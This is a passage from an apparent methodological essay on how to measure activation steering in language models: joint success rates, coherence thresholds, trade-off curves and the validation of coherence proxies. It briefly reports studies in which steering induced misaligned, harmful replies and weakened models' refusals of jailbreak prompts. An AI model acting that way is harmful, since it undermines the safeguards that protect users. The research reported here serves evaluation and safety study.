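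Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, steered four models towards metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm. Each model had to continue a plain image caption, and the prompt did not mention figurative language. An LLM judge decided whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech, and separately rated its coherence from 0 to 4. A continuation counted as a joint success if it contained the intended figure and its coherence rating was at least 2. A rating of 2 meant that the text was understandable and related to the prompt but had a clear flaw.

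When the vector and the prompt were in the same language, steering raised the joint success rate of Qwen3 8B from 7.9% to 17.1%, while mean coherence fell from 3.77 to 3.02. Both changes occurred because steering produced more good figurative replies and more bad replies, and only the good ones count towards the joint rate.

A larger comparison on the same model, with vectors from one language applied to prompts in another, gives enough detail to separate the two groups:

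| Share of replies | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the intended figure | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Contains the figure, coherence at least 2 | 8.5% | 17.9% |
| Coherence below 2 | 1.5% | 20.9% |

Steering produced about two additional incoherent replies for every additional joint success. Only 2.1% of all steered replies were incoherent and contained the figure, and about nine in ten incoherent replies did not contain it.

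The benefit can also vary a lot for a similar loss of coherence. With same-language vectors, mean coherence fell by about half a point in both Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, but the joint rate rose by 2.1 percentage points in Llama and 5.2 in Ministral.

A low joint rate can mean either that steering was too weak to change the model or that it was strong enough to wreck the text. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, the share of replies that were harmful and scored above 50 for coherence rose over the lower steering strengths and fell at higher ones, where the output degenerated.

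Liu and colleagues tested sarcasm steering on Qwen3 8B with 100 English prompts at each strength. At a strength of 1.0, the judge found sarcasm in 1% of the replies, and mean coherence was 3.98. At 1.5, it found no sarcasm, and mean coherence was 0.76. The joint rate was close to zero at both strengths.

Reporting the individual rates next to the joint rate can separate the causes. Xenos and colleagues did this for 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B, where a reply passed if the judge scored it at least 1 on both concept and fluency. The table shows averages over the last three turns.

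| Method | Shows the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, the directions in which the concept's own examples vary most | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| RepE, the main direction separating the concept's examples from the others | 34% | 6% | 2% |
| Average-difference vector | 50% | 13% | 10% |
| System prompt | 71% | 100% | 71% |
| Contrastive covariance steering (CCS) | 98% | 83% | 80% |

PCA and RepE have similar joint rates, but PCA left the text almost unchanged while RepE destroyed it. A researcher could try a stronger setting for PCA, but this would probably make RepE worse. CCS, the paper's own method, removes from the steering vector the directions along which other concepts also vary.

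The share of replies that both show the target concept and are fluent has to be counted from individual replies, because the separate rates only give a range for it. In the first three turns, 51% of the replies steered with the average-difference vector showed the concept and 65% were fluent. The share that did both could therefore have been anywhere from 16% to 51%, and it was actually 36%.

### Coherence thresholds

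With a threshold, the researcher first rules out any setting whose text is too poor, then picks the remaining setting with the strongest target behaviour. Liu and colleagues chose their layers this way, trying three in each model, keeping those with a mean coherence above 2.5 on validation prompts, and taking the one that produced the intended figure most often. If no layer had passed, they would have chosen from all three, so a paper that uses such a rule should report whether any setting met the threshold.

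As with repetition counts, an average can hide broken replies. If 14% of replies score 0 for coherence and the rest score 100, the average is 86, which still meets a minimum of 85. Requiring, say, 95% of replies to meet the minimum individually would prevent this.

Thresholds can also change what a comparison covers. For emotions and personality traits, Xenos and colleagues report the strongest effect among settings that score above 85 out of 100 for both fluency and keeping to the task. Their main AxBench results use no threshold, but in an appendix they tested several minimums that the judge's fluency and relevance ratings both had to reach. To keep the comparison fair, they included only the concepts for which every method on every model had a setting that passed. The table gives the average improvement in AxBench score over the unsteered models.

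| Minimum rating | Concepts left | CCS | Linear AcT | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | +404% | +198% | +193% |
| 1.0 | 50 | +368% | +182% | +180% |
| 1.2 | 50 | +303% | +162% | +138% |
| 1.4 | 45 | +193% | +128% | +96% |
| 1.5 | 32 | +184% | +138% | +119% |
| 1.6 | 11 | +91% | +74% | +87% |
| 1.7 | 0 | none | none | none |

The averages for PCA and Linear AcT rose when the minimum went from 1.4 to 1.5, but only because 13 concepts that the two methods handled badly dropped out. A stricter minimum only removes settings from the choice, so it can't raise the best score for any one concept. At 1.7, the same fraction of the scale as 85 out of 100, nothing was left to compare.

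The judge's strictness probably explains part of this loss. In the human study, the judge gave 175 of the 296 replies (59%) a fluency rating of 1, while people gave 77% of them a 2. An average of 1.7 is hard to reach with a judge this strict, even with careful steering.

Averaging each method over its own set of targets also makes the comparison unfair. When Xenos and colleagues raised the minimum for personality traits from 85 to 90, Linear AcT overtook CCS, with an average improvement of 25% against 17%. But on Gemma 2 9B, Linear AcT had no acceptable setting for one of the five traits, so its average left that trait out, while the CCS average included all five. A simple remedy is to count a target with no acceptable setting as zero improvement, since the researcher would have to leave the model unsteered.

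Dropping weak steering vectors can have the same effect as dropping concepts. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that sparse autoencoder features did badly in AxBench partly because many of them respond to a concept in the input without promoting it in the output. They measured how much each feature raises the probability of its own typical tokens and discarded features with low values. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the AxBench score rose from 0.293 without this filter to 0.546 with its strictest version.

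Each AxBench concept comes from one such feature, so discarding a feature probably removes its concept from the evaluation. If so, the 0.546 covers only the concepts that suit this kind of steering, while the scores that Arad and colleagues report for other methods cover the whole benchmark. Comparing the methods would require the other methods' scores on the same remaining concepts. The filter is still useful in practice, because researchers can use it to decide in advance which features are worth trying.

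### When broken text passes for the target behaviour

All these summaries assume that the score for the target behaviour is accurate, but damaged text can raise that score too. The simplest case is a score that counts words, such as the one Arad and colleagues used, which was the number of concept-related tokens in a continuation of up to 20 tokens. When they steered with a feature for hair at a suitable strength, the model described a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers", which uses the word twice. At a higher strength, the model repeated "hair" over and over and scored many times higher.

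Arad and colleagues chose the steering strength by dividing success by perplexity, after scaling both. This score doesn't filter out repetitive loops, because loops contain many concept tokens and have low perplexity. They avoided this problem by separately excluding any strength at which the average number of concept tokens was above 3.

LLM judges can make a similar mistake by following their instructions. The AxBench prompt for the concept rating includes an instruction to disregard grammar and logical coherence, so a string of words about hair may well get the highest rating. This is reasonable if a fluency rating of 0 then makes the overall score 0, but misleading if a paper reports only the concept rating.

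The problem is harder when the target itself resembles degraded text. Xenos and colleagues left concepts about punctuation and function words (such as "the" and "of") out of their human study, because nobody can tell successful steering towards them from degradation. Metaphor is a less obvious case, because a metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, and so does much incoherent text.

Liu and colleagues' tests of metaphor at different strengths suggest that this happens. The judge found metaphors in 35.0% of the unsteered replies from Qwen3 8B and in 65.0% at a strength of 1.0. At 2.0, it still found them in 45.5% (35 of the 77 replies with valid verdicts), although mean coherence had fallen to 0.94 out of 4. Only 23 replies at that strength had a coherence of at least 2, so at least 12 of the 35 supposed metaphors were in text that was incoherent or had no valid coherence rating.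 Anyone who looked only at the metaphor rate would conclude that steering at 2.0 still worked better than no steering.

Steering with random vectors can show how much of an effect comes from disturbance alone. On English prompts, Liu and colleagues found the intended figure in 10.2% of unsteered replies from Qwen3 8B, 13.8% under random vectors, and 21.9% under the real steering vectors of the same strength. Any disturbance of that size might therefore have produced nearly a third of the apparent gain. In most other combinations of model and language, random vectors changed the rate very little. However, a random vector may do less damage than a real one of equal strength. The comparison is fairer if both damage ordinary text equally, as in Sadeghi and Becker's study of abstentions.

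Raj's puzzling hallucination result may be another example, if damaged text contains more invented facts whichever way the vector points.

### Trade-off curves

A trade-off curve shows the target behaviour on one axis and the damage on the other, with one point for each steering strength. Readers can apply their own limit on damage. One method is clearly better than another if it produces more of the behaviour at every level of damage. If the curves cross, the better method depends on the limit, as Heyman and Vandeputte found when they changed the minimum coherence required of steered models.

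SteerScope (Yang et al., October 2026) is the broadest comparison of this kind. It covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Of its 15 metrics, one measures how well the reply expresses the concept, and three measure how a method depends on its training data and the language of the prompt.

The other eleven metrics measure side effects. Two are the familiar ratings for fluency and relevance. The rest cover knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, exact instruction-following, truthfulness, social bias in two settings, harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, and refusals of harmless requests. For each metric, Yang and colleagues calculate how much worse the steered model does than the unsteered model and divide the difference by the length of the scale. They average the eleven results to get the composite side effect. A value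 of 0.10 means the metrics got worse by an average of 10% of their scales.

On both models, no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. The prompting baseline puts a short instruction, written by a language model for each concept, in front of the user's request. Prompting isn't necessarily better for every purpose, because some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly, as the table shows for the smaller model on English prompts. All three ratings run from 0 to 2.

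| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR is the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's token-by-token method that acts on every layer. It produces more of the concept than prompting does but drifts further from the instruction, which might be acceptable to someone who needs the concept to be prominent. The average-difference vector is worse than prompting on all three measures.

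A-PSR also beats prompting on the AxBench score, which is a harmonic mean, so this score and the trade-off curve lead to different conclusions about the method. The score includes only two kinds of damage, and A-PSR's strong concept rating outweighs both. Yang and colleagues also count nine other kinds of damage.

The composite side effect gives all eleven metrics equal weight, so it can understate a severe loss in one of them. If a model's fluency fell from perfect to zero and nothing else changed, the composite would rise by only 0.09. A-PSR's loss of 0.48 points in relevance adds just 0.02. Collapsed text may even improve the metric for harmful answers. The composite works best as a summary of moderate steering, and a researcher who mainly cares about coherence should plot coherence on its own.

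Weak steering doesn't always cause damage. Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions improved side-effect metrics compared with the unsteered model. Reversing the steering direction removed or reversed the improvement, so these gains depended on the particular concept.

### Choosing an operating point

Which steering strength looks best can depend on how the scores are summarised. Suppose a researcher steers a model towards impatience, collects 100 free-text replies at each of three strengths, and rates each reply from 0 to 2 for impatience, task success and coherence.

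| | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly impatient, otherwise good (2, 2, 2) | 10 | 45 | 30 |
| Mildly impatient, otherwise good (1, 2, 2) | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Not impatient, otherwise good (0, 2, 2) | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Impatient words in broken text (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 20 | 70 |
| Average impatience | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Average harmonic mean | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Joint success, every rating at least 1 | 60% | 55% | 30% |
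| Coherent replies | 100% | 80% | 30% |

Choosing α by impatience alone would give α = 6, where most of the text is broken. The harmonic mean is highest at α = 4 because it gives more weight to strong impatience. The joint success rate is highest at α = 2, where more replies are at least mildly impatient and otherwise good. If the researcher counts only replies with full marks, which excludes mild impatience, the joint rate is highest at α = 4.

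The joint success rate measures how often a user will get a usable reply, provided the passing mark matches the intended use. A threshold is better when the application sets a firm limit on damage. If at least 90% of replies must be coherent, only α = 2 is acceptable, but if 75% is enough, α = 4 is also acceptable and has a stronger effect. When nobody has set a limit, or readers will have different ones, a curve is the most informative way to compare methods. The harmonic mean is convenient for ranking many methods on a benchmark that needs a single number, but the individual ratings should appear beside it.

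Whichever score the researcher maximises, the highest average will tend to overstate the true value, because noise will have raised it. Suppose the scores of individual replies have a standard deviation of 0.8, so the average of five replies has a standard error of about 0.36. If 14 steering strengths were equally good and their errors independent, the one with the highest average would appear about 0.6 points better than it really was.

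AxBench comes close to this situation because Wu and colleagues chose among 14 strengths for each concept using only five instructions. They used separate instructions for the final score, which removes the inflation, although the chosen strength may still be a poor one. Xenos and colleagues also chose a strength for each concept, but they apparently used the same prompts for the final score, so their AxBench results are probably somewhat too high for every method.

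Yang and colleagues pick one steering strength per method from about 5,000 replies. They acknowledge that they choose and evaluate it on the same replies, but with so many replies, any resulting inflation in the results should be tiny. The disadvantage is that each method must use the same strength for every concept. In Xenos and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the best strength for the average-difference vector ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, depending on the concept.

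An operating point may also stop working well when the prompts change. Yang and colleagues chose their strengths on English prompts and then tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller Gemma model, the average-difference vector raised the concept score by 0.31 points both in English and in the other languages. But the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 points and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58, which the concept score alone would not have shown.

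## Testing whether a proxy measures coherence

The reliability of a trade-off curve or joint success rate depends on the measurements used to calculate it. For coherence, researchers usually have to rely on proxies, such as the parse rate, an LLM judge's rating or accuracy on a benchmark. Psychologists had a similar problem because they can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly. In the 1950s, they worked out what evidence is needed to show that a proxy measures what it is meant to measure.

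### Agreement and difference

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. This correlation shows that the test predicts sweating, but more evidence is needed to show that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

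Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that a measure should agree with independent measures of the same quality (convergent evidence) and agree less with measures of other qualities (discriminant evidence). Both kinds of evidence are necessary because every score reflects the measurement method as well as the quality. In a 1934 study they reanalysed, schoolchildren rated one another, and the ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. Rated courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy on a word-association test. The 0.74 probably reflects a general impression of each classmate more than any link between the two virtues.

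A proxy for coherence is valid to the extent that it agrees with independent measures of coherence and differs from measures of other qualities, such as keeping to the format, answering correctly or showing the target behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl treat validity as a matter of degree, so it is more useful to estimate how valid a proxy is than to declare it valid.

A measure can respond to the state it is meant to track but be more closely associated with a different one. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with readings of the same states from the models' activations. Steering along a state's direction moved its rating the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But in only 9 of the 32 was the rating more closely associated with the reading for its own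 state than with any other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating followed the reading for interest (0.77) far more closely than the reading for wellbeing (0.10).

### From a lost format to incoherence

The argument "the model lost the format, so it is incoherent" has four premises:

1. The program found no answer in the required form.
2. The program is right, and the form is missing.
3. The unsteered model keeps the form on the same prompts, so steering caused the loss.
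4. When steering makes this model lose the form, it does so by making the text incoherent.

The parse rate supplies the first premise, a hand check of rejected replies tests the second, and the unsteered baseline tests the third. The fourth premise is the weakest because steering can also make a model wordier or more likely to refuse.

How often the inference is right depends on three quantities. Let c be the share of replies that are incoherent, s the share of incoherent replies that lose the format, and f the share of coherent replies that lose it. Then

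$$P(\text{incoherent} \mid \text{format lost}) = \frac{sc}{sc + f(1-c)}$$

Suppose 90% of incoherent replies lose the format (s = 0.9). If half of all replies are incoherent and 5% of the coherent ones lose the format, then 95% of the replies that lose the format are incoherent. If instead 5% of all replies are incoherent and 30% of the coherent ones lose the format, only 14% of the replies that lose it are incoherent. A researcher who tested only incoherent text would miss this difference, because s is the same in both cases.

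Cronbach and Meehl describe how coaching can test this kind of inference. If coaching raises pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Prefilling a model's answer is a form of coaching that can raise the parse rate without making the model's own text more coherent, which is evidence against using the parse rate to measure coherence.

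### Missing answer tags

The best evidence for the inference comes from Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*. They tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, a tool that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to a model's sparse autoencoder features. They used 14 requests and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and told two Llama models to reason step by step before answering. Each question appeared in four conditions (alone, with the request in the prompt, with Auto Steer, and with both), giving 9,576 replies per model. GPT-4o-mini rated the replies from 1 to 5 for coherence and for the requested behaviour.

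| Condition | Behaviour, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Coherence, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% | 4.41 | 79.0% |

The models had to mark their answers with a tag, and Sprejer and colleagues report that a missing tag correlated strongly with incoherence. The fourth premise is plausible in their setting. The models could write any number of sentences before the tag, so a wordy model could still keep the format. The damage was also severe, with a median coherence of about 2 for the steered 8-billion-parameter model, so a missing tag was likely to come from incoherent text.

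Neither condition holds for a question that must be answered with only a letter, where any full sentence breaks the format, or for a weaker vector that leaves most text intact. Sprejer and colleagues tested one steering method at its default strength, so their data can't show how the relationship changes with weaker steering.

The paper's coherence scale also measures whether replies stay on task. Its lowest score includes off-task replies, such as a memorised answer on another topic, even if they make perfect sense. The judge saw the prompt as well as the reply, so part of the link between missing tags and low coherence may reflect replies that ignored the task. The paper acknowledges that nobody compared the judge's ratings with human ones.

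Sprejer and colleagues also found that coherence and accuracy correlated across individual replies, at 0.302 for the smaller model and 0.307 for the larger one. Replies were correct 30–35% of the time when their coherence score was 1 and 70–90% of the time when it was 5. They conclude that steering strong enough to garble the text also destroys the reasoning behind it.

The scoring rule creates part of this correlation, because it counts a missing tag as a wrong answer. Suppose half of the replies are coherent, and any reply with a tag is correct 60% of the time, whether or not it is coherent. If every coherent reply has a tag but half of the incoherent ones don't, the scored accuracy is 60% for coherent replies and 30% for incoherent ones. The correlation is then 0.30, even though incoherence had no effect on the accuracy of the tagged answers. The real data may be less extreme, and garbled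 reasoning probably leads to more mistakes. Recovering answers from the untagged replies would help show how large that effect is.

### Averages and single replies

Across the four conditions in the table, average coherence and average accuracy correlate at 0.98 for the smaller model and 0.99 for the larger one, far above the earlier correlation of 0.30. Four points are very few, but averaging often raises correlations, here because it removes most of the variation in how hard the questions are.

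Averages at each steering strength can also correlate perfectly when a proxy is nearly useless for judging single replies. The table shows an invented sweep in which format loss and incoherence both become more common as steering gets stronger, but at any given strength, a reply that loses the format is no more likely to be incoherent than one that keeps it.

| Steering strength | Replies | Format lost | Incoherent | Both |
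|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 6 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| 8 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 16 |

Across the four steering strengths, the share of replies that lost the format and the share that are incoherent have a correlation of exactly 1, but across the 400 individual replies the correlation is only 0.07. Of the 100 replies that lost the format, 30 (30%) are incoherent, compared with 70 (23%) of the 300 that kept it. Discarding the off-format replies as incoherent would therefore remove 70 coherent replies and miss 70 of the 100 incoherent ones.

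The parse rate could still help compare different strengths of this vector, because both problems grow together. It would fail for a vector that makes the model answer in coherent full sentences, since the two problems were linked only because the first vector happened to cause both.

### Benchmark accuracy as a proxy

Accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark is another common proxy for whether a steered model still works. It is easy to reproduce and needs no judge. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, asked the same 2,000 MMLU questions at every steering strength and read the answers from the logits. Within the main range of strengths, accuracy fell by no more than 2.25 percentage points in any of 11 models.

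*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) used such results to rule out general damage as the reason steering had made models more likely to comply with jailbreak prompts. It found that the largest changes in accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, were typically below 5%, and concluded that steering itself had weakened the safeguards. This is a sensible use of benchmarks, since a badly damaged model would probably fail them. But one model's MMLU accuracy changed by as much as 12.3 points. Another model scored only 22.0% without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its unchanged score is weak evidence that steering did no damage.

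Multiple-choice accuracy sometimes agrees with open-ended tests. Herbster and colleagues found that one of their methods lowered Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU accuracy by about 4 points when steering towards compassion and about 16 when steering towards honesty. Under honesty steering, the model also did worse on two benchmarks of written replies. The researchers explain that the method treated neutral text as insufficiently honest and corrected it needlessly. The agreement among the three benchmarks is some evidence that honesty steering disrupted the model.

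The main objection, made by Macocco and colleagues, is that multiple-choice questions can't measure changes in generated text. They add that MMLU tests the recognition of facts, which has little to do with common aims of steering such as style or persona. The objection is strongest when the model writes no text and researchers read answers from its probabilities, as with Raj's capability budgets.

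Accuracy can also change for reasons unrelated to coherence. In SteerScope, weak steering improved some metrics, including MMLU. Yang and colleagues also ranked steering methods by how much damage they did on each side-effect metric. The rankings agreed only partly for the smaller Gemma 2 model and more closely for the larger one, perhaps because the larger model can solve questions that draw on several abilities at once. A steering method that looks harmless on one metric can therefore look damaging on another.

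A large fall in accuracy is a good reason to read the replies, but stable accuracy is only weak evidence that they are coherent. Having the model write out its reasoning, as Sprejer and colleagues did, makes the benchmark more informative because researchers can rate the same replies for coherence.

### Control questions

Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for half the questions in a yes-or-no benchmark, and steering makes the model say "yes" to all of them. Accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing, even if every reply is coherent. Control questions can detect this shift, as long as the researcher chooses ones where the model could change its answer.

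Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, then removed the vector and asked whether an injection had taken place. With a document in the prompt that explained how a model might detect one, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. They also asked four kinds of control question:

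| Control question | Example | Largest change in "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly no | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | Under 0.2 points |
| Clearly yes | Is water composed of hydrogen and oxygen? | Under 0.2 points |
| No clear answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 points |
| No, but often mistaken | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 points |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they appear, because the probability of "yes" on a question with an obvious answer can barely change even under a strong general shift. If steering adds 2 to the logit of "yes" relative to "no", a probability of 0.1% rises only to 0.7%, but a probability of 50% rises to 88%. The pizza question is a better control. A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% needs a logit shift of about 4.4, which would move a 50% question to about 99%. The pizza question moved by at most 8 points, so a uniform shift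 towards "yes" can't explain the result. The snake question leaves more doubt, since in several conditions questions like it moved more than the main one.

Control questions can also miss a bias towards "yes" if their wording differs too much from the main question's. Lederman and Mahowald found little bias on simple control questions, but more on questions framed like their main one. At a layer and strength where their injection test worked well, the larger Qwen3 model said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and answered yes in 16.3% of coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The main question still got more "yes" answers than any of these controls at that layer.

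### Random directions

Random vectors are a standard control, which Liu and colleagues used to separate the effect of a direction from the effect of simply disturbing the model. Raj tested 20 random vectors, each as long as the real vector, at each of 109 operating points. They raised the forced-choice score by 0.001 on average, compared with 0.124 for the real vectors. Martorell and Bianchi's results with two small Llama models were less clear: the real direction had a larger effect than all 20 random ones in only four of eight cases.

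Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, so *SteerCheck* (2026) recommends matching random and real vectors by how much they change the model's output on unrelated prompts. Raj also applied this stricter test, using 48 prompts about other behaviours to set the strength of each random vector, and the average gain was still near zero. These results show that the forced-choice effects depended on the vector's direction, but they don't show that the text stayed coherent.

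Random directions can also help test a coherence proxy, because steering with them can damage text without producing the target behaviour. If a judge gives low coherence scores to text steered towards malice but higher scores to equally broken text from a random vector, it is probably penalising the malice.

### A validation study

A researcher can test a coherence proxy with a few hundred human labels. The prompts should ask for a letter and a one-sentence reason, so that a reply can follow the format and still be incoherent. The replies should come from the unsteered model, the model steered with the vector at several strengths, and the model steered with random vectors of equal size. If those random vectors barely affect the text, the researcher should add stronger ones.

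The sample needs enough replies in all four cells of the two-by-two format and coherence table. The researcher can use the format program and a provisional judge to find candidates for the rarer cells, and continue until people have placed 100 replies in each cell. Two people label each reply for coherence without seeing the vector, the strength, the format instruction or the proxy's score, and a third settles disagreements. Human labels can also be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl warn that a psychiatrist's rating may be no better than the test it is supposed to check, so the study should report how often the first two people agreed.

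The researcher then calculates the proxy's error rate in each cell and uses an unselected sample to estimate how common each cell is at each steering strength. The table shows invented results for two proxies: an LLM judge and a rule that labels an output incoherent if it loses the format.

| Cell | Format rule, errors | LLM judge, errors | Share at weak steering | Share at strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
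| Coherent, in format | 0% | 2% | 80% | 20% |
| Coherent, off format | 100% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Incoherent, in format | 100% | 15% | 2% | 5% |
| Incoherent, off format | 0% | 3% | 8% | 25% |

By definition, the format rule is always right in two cells and wrong in the other two, so its overall error rate depends only on the share of replies in each cell. That rate is 12% at weak steering and 55% at strong steering. The judge's overall error rate also rises, from 4% to 12%, even though its error rate within each cell stays the same. At strong steering, 30% of the replies are incoherent, but the judge labels 39% as incoherent and the format rule labels 75%. A single accuracy figure from weak steering would not have shown the rise in error or the overestimates of incoherence. With 100 replies in a cell, an error rate of 20% has a margin of about 8 points either way, so detecting small differences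 between proxies requires larger samples.

Researchers can also test the proxy on edited replies, which takes little effort. Removing the answer letter from a coherent reply should leave its coherence score unchanged, while shuffling its words or reversing its reason should lower the score. Because the researcher made each edit, they know how the score should change without further labels. Comparing the proxy's errors on coherent replies with and without the target behaviour tests whether it penalises the behaviour itself. If the proxy relies on yes-or-no questions, researchers also need to ask control questions at the same steering strengths, with similar wording to the main questions and answers the model is uncertain about.

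After fixing the rubric, the cut-off and α, the researcher should run the final test on new prompts and newly labelled replies, because choosing α by measured coherence favours strengths at which the proxy happens to overestimate coherence. The researcher should report the new error rates even if they are worse, and should use another fresh sample if α is adjusted again. Using the proxy with a different vector or model also requires new labels, mainly for coherent replies that lose the format and incoherent replies that keep it.
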